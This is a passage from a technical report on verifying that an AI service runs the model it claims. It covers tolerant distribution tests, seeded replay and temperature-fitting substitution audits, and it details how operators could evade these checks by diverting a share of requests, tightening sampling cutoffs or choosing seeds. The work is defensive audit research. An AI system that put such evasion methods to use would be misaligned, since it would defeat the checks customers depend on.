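Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. The first term is the number of samples needed to test for exact equality, and the second is the additional number needed for tolerance. If ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, the second term soon dominates as the number of outputs, k, grows. For 100 outputs, √k is 10 and k/log k is about 22, but for a million outputs the figures are 1,000 and about 72,000.

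This favors auditing tool choices over free text. An audit with 20 tasks and five tools per task has 100 combinations, while even a short text has far more than a million possible values. A test can also tolerate some deviation without changing how the number of samples it needs grows. Canonne and colleagues put the limit on this tolerance at the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4). With 100 combinations and a deviation as large as the one in the example, the limit is about 0.05 in total variation, ignoring constants. With a million outputs, it is at most 0.0005.

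The number of extra samples needed to allow for tolerance depends on ε₁/ε₂². If a verifier halves both the tolerance and the smallest deviation worth catching, their ratio stays the same, but ε₁/ε₂² doubles and the second term grows by a factor of two to four. If the verifier has only samples from the reference, as with a closed model, there is another term, k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3). For a million outputs, k^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times √k.

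Real agents may need fewer samples than these worst cases. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) shows that if nearly all the probability falls on s outputs, a number of samples proportional to s is enough to learn the distribution approximately, even if nobody knows s beforehand. This applies to agents that almost always pick the same few tools. The paper also proves that tolerance at most squares the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, for properties that don't depend on which output is which. That bound doesn't cover a claimed policy, because swapping the labels of B and C turns the honest agent into the deviating one.

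### A tolerant test of toxicity and translation

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid the problem of a huge output space by reducing each answer to a score between 0 and 1. The score might measure how toxic a text is or how good a translation is. Their test compares a trusted baseline model with the model now in service:

1. Send the same prompt to both models and score the two answers, giving b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
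2. Feed both scores to a small neural network φ, trained on earlier prompts to tell the models apart. Its output always lies between −½ and ½.
3. Multiply the accumulated evidence by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
4. Report a change if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

The tolerance ε limits a distance, defined as the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network φ can achieve. If the true distance is at most ε, the mean multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The reasoning is the same as for the robust e-value, but this test needs only samples from the two models.

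The test subtracts ε nats from the evidence for each prompt, and some changes larger than ε add less than that. Suppose a score is always 0 or 1, and the share of ones rises from 45% to 55%. If the network's output can range from −0.45 to 0.45, the distance is 0.09. The best possible bet, however, gains only about 0.010 nats per prompt before the deduction. With ε = 0.02, the evidence shrinks on average, although the distance is more than four times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues argue that their test eventually detects every distance above ε. Their argument works for ε = 0 but not in general, because log(1 + x) is smaller than x. This problem doesn't affect the test's protection against false alarms.

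The test performed well on small models of the time with ε = 0. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral in stages, saving ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the version closest to the original within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

In one experiment with the tolerant test, Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned separately on five groups of unrelated tasks, and the test checked whether each resulting model's toxicity had changed. The tolerance ε was set to 0.0038, the estimated distance between the original model and the same model with a higher temperature (1.2 instead of 0.7), a lower top-p cutoff (0.7 instead of 0.9) and longer answers allowed. At low tolerances, the test detected a change in all five fine-tuned models in every one of 24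 runs of 4,000 samples. The detection rate for each model fell as the tolerance approached that model's distance from the original.

In the translation experiment, the harmless change was adding worked examples to the prompt. This shifted Llama 3 8B's outputs by an estimated 0.0072, which the experimenters used as ε. The test then detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, another developer's multilingual model, in nearly all runs after only 100 samples.

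The result reversed with larger models. Worked examples raised the average translation score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance set from the estimated distance was 0.0604. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123. The test compared Aya-23-35B with Llama 3 70B without worked examples and found no significant difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples. An operator could have replaced Llama 3 70B with Aya-23-35B and passed the test. The tolerance correctly reflected how much a prompt can change translation quality, but it was also wide enough to let a different model of similar quality pass.

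The score also limits which departures the test can detect, as counting only calls to A would in the three-tool example. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which change behavior only in response to rare triggers.

### How to justify a tolerance

Richter and colleagues base the tolerance on evidence by measuring how far harmless changes move the reference copy. But this covers only the changes that the verifier tried, and the measured distance can be too low because the network trained to find differences between two models may not find the largest one. In their experiments, the estimated distances for two of the altered models kept rising until the researchers had used the entire dataset. An underestimate makes the tolerance too strict, so honest operators could be falsely accused.

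A contract could set the tolerance instead. If an operator serves the claimed model for all but a share ε of requests, the policy moves by at most ε in total variation, whatever the operator does with the rest. A customer who thinks deviations in 1% of requests are not worth a dispute could therefore set the tolerance at 0.01. But this tolerance is based on what the customer will accept, and an honest operator's system prompt may move the policy much farther.

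The table shows how much different tolerances weaken the test in the three-tool example with varying temperature, using the unclipped e-value. The last column gives the share of requests that an operator could send to the deviating agent without leaving the null, if the claimed model handles the rest at temperature 1.

| Tolerance ε | Nats per action | Actions to reach a ratio of 100 | Share that can deviate |
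|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 38 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.104 | 44 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 0.088 | 53 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 112 | 41% |
| 0.08 | below 0 | never | 61% |

Even with no tolerance, the operator can divert 9% of requests to the substitute undetected, because a mixture of honest temperatures would produce the same tool choices. A tolerance of 0.02 raises that share to 22%, and no amount of data would lower it. If the substitute cost a tenth as much to run, diverting that many requests would cut the operator's costs by about 20%.

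The share is this large because the two agents differ so little in their tool choices. If a substitute differed from the claimed model by 0.5 in total variation, and the null contained only policies within 0.02 of a single policy, the operator could divert only 4% of requests. The verifier can therefore gain by choosing tasks on which substitutes behave very differently from the claimed model but harmless prompts have little effect on the claimed model's behavior. On such tasks, honest operators need less tolerance, and dishonest operators can divert fewer requests within a given tolerance.

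Rare but serious actions need their own limit. With ε = 0.02, the agent may do anything in one action out of 50, including deleting files. Moving a given amount of probability from one search engine to another counts the same in total variation as moving it from searching to deleting. For a tool like D, the verifier would do better to limit specifically how often an honest agent may call it.

The verifier can test the same record at every tolerance ε, without choosing one in advance, and report the largest at which the test rejects. This needs no correction for multiple testing because the nulls are nested. The report overstates the distance only if the test rejects at the operator's true distance, which happens at most 5% of the time. After 100 typical actions from the deviating agent, the verifier could report with 95% confidence that the agent's policy is more than 0.057 from every honest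 mixture of temperatures. With more data this figure rises toward 0.078, the limit of the unclipped e-value, although the true distance is 0.141. The operator can answer by disclosing a prompt that moves the claimed model at least the reported distance in the same direction.

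## Replaying an agent's output with a shared random seed: allowing for numerical noise

The tests described so far compare distributions because an agent's individual choices are partly random. That randomness comes from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore repeat the operator's draws and predict each token, not just its probability. But the same weights, prompt and seed can give different outputs on different machines.

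### Why the same weights give different outputs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

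Each logit depends on many long sums, which a graphics chip (GPU) splits into parts. The program that does this for one operation is called a kernel. Software libraries choose different kernels for different chips and input sizes, and each kernel adds in its own order. The input size depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Willison (2025), quoting an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, gives varying server load as the main reason most services' outputs vary.

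Most of this variation comes from details of the operator's setup that the verifier doesn't know, rather than from randomness. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical bits from repeated runs after fixing the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size. Some kernels for compressed weights were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order the processors finish. The number of other requests in the batch affected the output, but their text did not.

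Rounding changes a token only when two options are nearly tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small models on three types of Nvidia GPU at temperature 0, where the model always takes the option with the highest logit. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Switching GPUs typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.063, and the share of positions with a gap below a small number x was roughly 0.1x. Only half of the changes go in the direction that can reverse the order, so the chance of a different token at each position is about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3%. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one difference is about 61%. After the first difference, the model continues from different text, and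 the two outputs can become very different.

The number format also affects the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but outputs differed between the two formats on 49% to 100% of prompts.

### Rounding or engine defaults

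The serving software, or inference engine, can also change outputs through its default settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a reference library, using the same weights, prompts, hardware and requested decoding parameters. The largest difference was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the model solved 78.47% with the reference library and 61.87% with the engine Ollama. The model's answers with Ollama differed from its answers with the reference library on 27.37% of the questions.

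Most of that gap came from two things Ollama did, not from rounding. It added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when instructed to leave the prompt alone, and it applied a repetition penalty by default, although the researchers had requested the same decoding parameters everywhere. Removing the token raised accuracy by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. These gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap.

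The purely numerical effects were smaller and had no consistent direction. Many engines reuse computations for the part of a prompt they have already processed. Turning this off raised the same model's score on 198 science questions by 3.54 percentage points (a net seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points (a net one question) in another engine, llama.cpp.

A verifier can add a default to the list of honest settings, as with the two accepted precisions in the Llama audit. There are too many combinations of chips, kernels and batch sizes to list, but each usually moves the logits only slightly, so a test that measures how close a mismatch was can allow for them.

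### Recomputing each token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a test. DiFR stands for "divergence from reference". It relies on the Gumbel-max method, which the widely used engine vLLM and many others use to sample tokens. For each option a, the engine draws a random number g(a) from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel. It then picks the option with the largest value of

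z(a) + T × g(a),

where z is the logit and T the temperature. This gives the same probabilities as the temperature formula at the start of the report, but all the randomness is now in g, which the seed determines.

1. The operator generates an output with an agreed seed and returns the tokens.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole output into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.
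3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token it would have chosen at each position.
4. The score is the total for the verifier's token minus the total for the operator's token, both computed with the verifier's logits. It is zero if the tokens match.
5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold.

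Because the second step uses the operator's own earlier tokens, one early mismatch does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

In the three-tool example, the verifier's logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. Suppose rounding on an honest operator's hardware changes the logits to 1.95, 1.05 and 0, an exaggerated error. The deviating agent has logits 2, 0 and 1. The table shows the totals for two draws of the random numbers.

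| Draw | Agent | A | B | C | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30, 0.62, 0.10 | Verifier's copy | 1.70 | 1.62 | 0.10 | A | – |
| | Honest operator | 1.65 | 1.67 | 0.10 | B | 0.08 |
| | Deviating agent | 1.70 | 0.62 | 1.10 | A | 0 |
| −0.50, 0.90, 1.20 | Verifier's copy | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.20 | B | – |
| | Honest operator | 1.45 | 1.95 | 1.20 | B | 0 |
| | Deviating agent | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 | C | 0.70 |

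On the first draw, the honest operator's choice differs from the verifier's while the deviating agent's matches it, so a single mismatch proves little. Over many draws, the honest operator's choice differs in about 2% of actions, and these mismatches never score above 0.10. The deviating agent's choice differs in 24%. Without rounding, the deviating agent's first mismatch would come after about four actions on average. By comparison, the likelihood ratio took about 30 actions to reach 100, even with both policies known exactly.

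A shared seed also helps a verifier catch an operator who adjusts a model's temperature to pass some tests of distributions. One such test, which doesn't need the seed, checks the average log-probability of the operator's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits and adjusted its temperature until this average matched the reference. The log-probability test then did little better than guessing, but DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compressed model.

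### A threshold from a pool of honest machines

No formula gives the scores that honest rounding produces, so Karvonen and colleagues measured them. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia A100 and H200 GPUs, using either one GPU or four. They also ran the models on an H200 with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The verifier pools the scores from the setups it accepts as honest, uses the pool as a composite null built from samples, and flags an operator whose average score is unusually high for that pool.

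Setting one threshold from pooled batches limits false accusations only on average across setups. Suppose four setups contribute equally, and the verifier sets the threshold so that 1% of honest batches exceed it. If one setup is much noisier than the others, it may produce nearly all of those batches, so an honest operator using it would face a false accusation rate of almost 4%. Calculating a 1% threshold for each setup and using the highest would keep the rate at or below 1% for every setup. The same reasoning applies to rejecting only when every listed reference fails.

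Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match between operator and verifier. This was true of the two smaller models in every honest setup, with about 99% matching. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99.9% of tokens matched when both sides used the same H200 setup, but only 97% matched when the operator used a single A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software.

Most tokens also match when the operator deviates. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B still produced the predicted token 93% of the time, because at most positions the model gives one token nearly all the probability. Detection therefore requires averaging scores over a batch of tokens. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random batch from the deviating operator scores higher than one from an honest operator. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the 4-bit copy, the AUC was 0.9993 with batches of 300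 tokens.

The AUC covers every threshold, including those that would accuse many honest operators. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds with a false accusation rate below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 10,000 tokens to reach that level.

### How an honest A100 hid a change in temperature

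When the operator and verifier used the same H200 setup, DiFR could distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens. When the pool also included the A100 and four-GPU runs, the test did no better than guessing at false accusation rates below 1%, even with 10,000 tokens.

The table's last column gives the share of tokens that the verifier's cutoff on unlikely tokens would have excluded. The averages and percentiles leave out these tokens.

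| Operator's setup | Tokens that match | Average score | 99.9th percentile | Outside the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, same as verifier | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| H200, four GPUs | 98% | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| A100, one GPU | 97% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| H200, Hugging Face | 95% | 0.06 | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| H200, temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.40% |
| H200, 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

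An operator who changed the temperature looks more honest by average score than one who only used an A100. In the formula for the totals, raising T from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the random numbers by 1.1, which changes the choice only if two options were nearly tied. In the three-tool example, this changes 2.8% of choices, and no mismatch can score above 0.18. A pool that allows for the A100's much larger scores also has to allow for these smaller ones, and collecting more tokens does not help.

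It isn't clear why the A100 scores were so large for Qwen3-30B-A3B and not for the other two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so a tiny rounding difference might sometimes select a different subnetwork, but Karvonen and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effect of software differences.

A different statistic can recover the lost signal. The average log-probability did detect the change in temperature, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Counting the tokens outside the cutoff might also work, since about 40 in 10,000 fall outside it at temperature 1.1, compared with about 11 in an honest run on an A100. Karvonen and colleagues recommend monitoring several statistics at once. The verifier must then divide the significance level among them, as the Llama audit did with its sets of prompts.

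The Hugging Face runs are a harder case because they used the right weights and settings, yet their average score was higher than that of the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the main pool because the differences were as large as those from the 8-bit memory. When these runs were included, the 8-bit memory became hard to detect, although the test still detected the 4-bit copy. But leaving them out means the null is misspecified for an honest operator who uses that software. Karvonen and colleagues let the user decide whether such differences are acceptable.

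They also suggest calibrating the test more simply by running one reference setup, making a deliberate small change such as the 8-bit memory, and accepting any operator whose output diverges no more than that change causes. This sets the tolerance openly instead of letting it depend on which machines happened to be in the pool.

### What the verifier needs for a replay

Replay requires the model's weights, the exact prompt, the temperature and cutoffs, the seed, and the code that turns the seed into random numbers. *Break Step* (2026) describes how two versions of vLLM's sampler use a request's seed differently, and Hugging Face's software doesn't use the Gumbel-max method. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend that operators adopt a common sampling procedure and let customers choose the seed. An operator that chose the seed itself could try many and keep one whose output suited it.

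An agent's prompt at each step includes everything that has happened so far, including the results of earlier tool calls. A search engine may return different results tomorrow, so the operator has to record each result for the replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which replays agents to find the causes of failures, records all such inputs. It also notes that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting, so customers can't request the settings that a replay needs.

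At temperature 0 the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the verifier needs no seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of a local BF16 copy, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit precision it advertised. This check covers only requests at temperature 0, so an operator could serve those honestly and send the rest to a cheaper model.

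Two of the other companies, Cerebras and DeepInfra, had higher scores. Their outputs suggested that both used an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. The researchers did not try to separate this from other causes.

Replay fails when the operator doesn't disclose the system prompt, because the verifier computes every logit from the wrong input. Suppose an honest operator's hidden prompt raises tool C's logit from 0 to 1. Even with the same seed and perfect arithmetic, the agent's choice differs from the verifier's in 12% of actions, with scores of up to 1. The verifier can't attribute these mismatches to rounding, so it accuses the operator. A threshold that allowed a 12% mismatch rate would also pass the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which mismatched on 7% of tokens.

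If the verifier doesn't know the prompt, the operator can disclose it, in confidence if necessary. Replay then also checks the disclosed prompt, because one that differs enough from the real prompt will produce many mismatches. If the verifier instead has a short list of possible prompts, it can replay the output under each and accuse the operator only if every replay fails.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a second method that needs neither the seed nor the temperature. The operator sends a compressed record of the network's internal values along with each token, and the verifier compares it with the values from its own copy. This method detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens. But the internal values depend on the prompt, so the method fails in the same way if the prompt is hidden. It also doesn't check how the operator sampled the tokens.

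### What bitwise-deterministic inference would solve

If the verifier could reproduce the operator's arithmetic bit for bit, it would not need a pool of honest machines or a threshold. Any mismatch would show that something differed from the declared setup. In the three-tool example, a temperature of 1.1, the kind of change that the A100 runs masked, would produce its first mismatch after about 35 actions on average.

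One way to get identical results is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that did this for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation, and the results matched on all three types of GPU. Other parts of the network still varied, and one test problem gave a different result on one GPU. According to *Vosti* (2026), kernels alone are not enough, because the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results also determines what the kernels receive. *CoRun* (2026) tested a complete system with seeded sampling at temperature 0.6. For outputs of up to eight tokens, the system returned the same tokens and log-probabilities whether a prompt ran alone or with 31 others. Earlier kernels whose results did not depend on batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, but Cankaya cites a report by DeepSeek that its V4 models achieve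 this with minimal overhead.

Cankaya proposes to leave the kernels alone and record the conditions instead. The operator logs the GPU model, weights, division of work, software versions and the batch size at every step. The verifier then repeats the calculation on matching hardware or emulates it on ordinary processors, as Cankaya did for a small Qwen model on four types of Nvidia GPU. If a share p of the operator's records is false, checking k random records finds at least one false record with probability

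1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, this is 96% even if only one record in a thousand is false.

Exact replay tolerates fewer honest mistakes. Cankaya found that moving between major versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an honest operator who forgot to log such an update could fail at the first mismatch. The hardware must also match. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs agreed exactly, but an A100 gave slightly different logits. EigenAI therefore assigns separate verifiers to each type of GPU.

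Even with exact arithmetic, the verifier needs to know which prompt and sampling settings the operator used. Cankaya's list omits sampling settings such as temperature, and *LLM-42* (2026) guarantees identical outputs only when those settings stay fixed. Cooper and colleagues ran into the prompt problem by accident. The standard system prompt for Llama 3.2 contains the current date, and some of their test runs continued past midnight. Up to 37.60% of outputs then appeared to depend on the GPU, even with the kernels designed to prevent this. The differences disappeared once the researchers fixed the date.

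## API-TAIL: estimating an unknown temperature from the audited responses

Replaying an agent's output requires a seed and exact settings, which most services don't disclose. *API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, needs only the text that a service returns and a copy of the claimed model's weights. It estimates the operator's temperature from the audited responses, then counts the responses that still seem unusual at that temperature.

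The method targets partial substitution, in which an operator sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. In a typical audit, the verifier sends 200 ordinary prompts and gets one response to each. The responses cost less than $0.16 in total, and scoring them takes two to eight minutes on one GPU.

### How surprising a response is

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gives it at temperature T. For the three-tool agent at temperature 1, a call to A has a surprisal of 0.41 nats, a call to B 1.41 and a call to C 2.41. The expected surprisal, the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, is 0.83 nats, and the standard deviation is 0.65.

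A long or varied response has a high total surprisal even when the claimed model wrote it. The verifier therefore subtracts the expected surprisal at each position and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

z(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √( Σ σ_t² ).

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, and H_t and σ_t² are its expected value and variance at that position. Suppose a session of 25 calls contains 14 calls to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. At temperature 1, its total surprisal is 25.2 nats, compared with an expected 20.8. The standard deviation of the total is about 3.26, so z is about 1.3.

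If the claimed model wrote the response at temperature T, z(T) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For long responses it is also roughly normal, so it exceeds 3 about once in 740 responses.

### Fitting the temperature to a batch

The verifier doesn't know T, so it computes every score at each temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the temperature whose scores sum closest to zero. The table shows an invented batch of eight sessions. Seven come from an honest agent running at a temperature somewhat above 1, and the eighth comes from a substitute that prefers tool C.

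| Session | A | B | C | z at temperature 1 | z at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5 | 2 | −0.50 | −1.74 |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 2 | −0.19 | −1.48 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 0.42 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0.73 | −0.67 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1.04 | −0.41 |
| 6 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 1.34 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3.19 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 5.95 | 3.87 |

At temperature 1, the scores average 1.5 and two of them exceed 3. The fitted temperature is 1.66, which brings their sum close to zero and leaves only the eighth session above 3. A verifier who assumed temperature 1 would also have counted the honest seventh session.

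The eighth session also affects the fit. Fitting without it would give a temperature of 1.32 and raise the session's score from 3.87 to 4.64. The same happens with real text. Replacing 10% of the short answers attributed to Qwen3.8-27B raised the average fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567, so the fit hid some of the evidence of the replacement.

Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) studied this double use of data in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, which covers p-values that treat a parameter estimated from the tested data as if it were the true one. When the average of the test statistic depends on that parameter, these p-values are conservative even in large samples, so the test rejects too rarely. API-TAIL avoids this error in its threshold by repeating the whole procedure, including the fit, on simulated honest audits. This doesn't recover the evidence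 of a deviation that is lost when the temperature is fitted to the audited responses.

### A threshold from 16 to 19 honest configurations

To set the threshold, the verifier runs its own copy of the model under each configuration it considers honest. It simulates 2,000 audits per configuration and finds the 95th percentile of the number of scores above 3. It uses the highest of these percentiles as the threshold and flags an endpoint only if the endpoint's count is higher.

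Suppose the pool for the eight-session audit has three configurations, with 95th percentiles of 0, 0 and 1. The threshold is then 1, so the batch in the table passes. Dropping the third configuration would lower the threshold to 0 and catch the substitution, but the test would then flag more than 5% of the batches from an honest operator with that configuration.

Like the rule for two numerical precisions in the Llama audit, taking the highest percentile keeps the false accusation rate at or below 5% for every configuration in the pool, apart from simulation error.

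The real pools contained 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. The configurations differed in temperature, cutoffs on unlikely tokens, presence and repetition penalties, and numerical precision. Each pool also included one default system prompt. The resulting thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 responses out of 200. A threshold of 1 would be enough if temperature were the only unknown and the scores were exactly normal. The higher thresholds protect operators whose settings a fitted temperature cannot fully match.

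API-TAIL weights the responses equally when it fits the temperature, which helps keep the thresholds low. Maximum likelihood, which the split likelihood ratio test uses, would give more weight to long and unpredictable responses. The two methods fit nearly the same temperature, but API-TAIL centers the same scores that it later counts, so honest penalties and prompts push fewer of them above 3. For longer answers from Qwen3.8-27B, fitting by maximum likelihood raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and lowered the power by 0.63.

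### When a setting looks like a substitute

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common in every response, so a single temperature value can account for the change. If a substitute model answers a tenth of the requests, the other responses don't change, and the substitute's responses may contain tokens that the claimed model would rarely choose at any plausible temperature. The test depends on this difference between a shift in all the responses and outliers in a few.

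An honest setting can also produce outliers. Suppose the operator's system prompt tells the three-tool agent to prefer tool C for questions about billing. If one session in eight concerns billing, the honest operator could produce exactly the batch in the table. Temperature can't account for this effect, because the effect is strong in a few sessions and absent from the rest.

Conversely, a substitute can shift the whole batch. The deviating agent from earlier sections, which prefers C to B, has the same average surprisal as an honest agent at a temperature of about 1.47. If it handled every request, the fitted temperature would be about 1.47 and the scores would center on zero. With long sessions, about one in 200 would score above 3, far below the thresholds used for real models. API-TAIL would miss this substitution, although comparing the calls to B and C would quickly reveal it. The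 experiments in *API-TAIL* replaced at most 25% of the responses.

### Detecting 10% substitution

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature of 0.5, with reasoning off, and answers of up to 400 tokens under each service's default sampling. To simulate a dishonest operator, they mixed real responses from substitutes into responses generated locally with the claimed model. The table gives the power when 10% of 200 responses came from the substitute.

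| Claimed model | Substitute | Up to 30 tokens | Up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
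| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Models from another developer were easy to detect, and the previous Qwen release was the hardest. The threshold for short Qwen answers was 7, so the test needed at least eight outliers, but the substitute produced only about 20 of the 200 responses (10%). At that share, the test's power against the outside provider's copy of the older Qwen model was 0.33. It fell to 0.09 when the share was 5%, or about ten responses, and rose to 0.62 with 400 requests and a 10% share.

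For longer answers, sending more requests did not help the test detect the same older model on the developer's platform. The test's power stayed at zero with 400 requests, and it never exceeded 0.07 even when this substitute wrote a quarter of the responses. The test performed much better against the outside provider's deployment of that model, so the difference probably comes from how the two services ran it.

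Default sampling settings may be the cause, though *API-TAIL* doesn't give one. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, Qwen's model card recommends keeping only the 20 most likely tokens and applying a top-p cutoff of 0.80. If the developer's platform applied similar cutoffs to the older release, it would have removed many of the unusual tokens that the test looks for. The short-answer requests turned off the top-p cutoff, and with those requests the test did detect this deployment in 42% of audits. A dishonest operator might evade the test by running the substitute with a tight cutoff.

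The verifier also needs the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. When the test used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is what many services report, its power for longer Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08. A verifier with a local copy of the weights can compute the probabilities of all tokens.

### The rank-based uniformity test under the same calibration

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also score one response per prompt, but they compare it with responses that the reference copy generates for the same prompt:

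1. The verifier gets one response from the operator and 100 from the reference copy, with the same requested settings.
2. It ranks the possible tokens at each position from most to least likely under the reference model, and scores each response by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.
3. It records the share r of reference responses that score below the operator's response, breaking ties at random.
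4. After repeating this for many prompts, it tests whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If both sides use the same policy, the operator's response is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference responses. To measure unevenness, the test sorts the n shares from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i )².

Shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a test statistic of 0.023. Shares of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the 5% cutoff of roughly 0.45.

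Using ranks can make the test less sensitive to formatting than the Hamming kernel of Model Equality Testing. One service that Zhu and colleagues audited left out the space at the start of each answer. The Hamming test rejected the service in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after they restored the space. The rank test rejected it in 19% of trials with the space still missing.

However, the rank test is designed to detect changes in decoding settings such as temperature and top-p. Zhu and colleagues consider this an advantage, but it is a drawback for a verifier who wants to detect only substitution.

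An adapted version that Mei and colleagues calibrated across their pool of honest configurations had zero power against 10% substitution by the closest sibling models, using 200 short answers, as did the Hamming test. Suppose one honest temperature raises the average share from 0.50 to 0.67, with a proportion x² of the shares falling below each value x. This adds about n/30 to the statistic, or 6.7 for 200 prompts, so the threshold must be at least about that high. A substitute that writes 10% of the responses adds at most about n × 0.1²/3, or 0.67, even if each of its responses ranks above every reference response. It would have to write about 32% of them to add 6.7. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both quantities grow in proportion to n.

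The rank test in the comparison did not use a fitted temperature. API-TAIL had zero power in three of its four main comparisons when Mei and colleagues fixed its temperature at 1, so much of its advantage probably comes from fitting the temperature. A rank test that also fitted the temperature might do better.

### False accusations on real services

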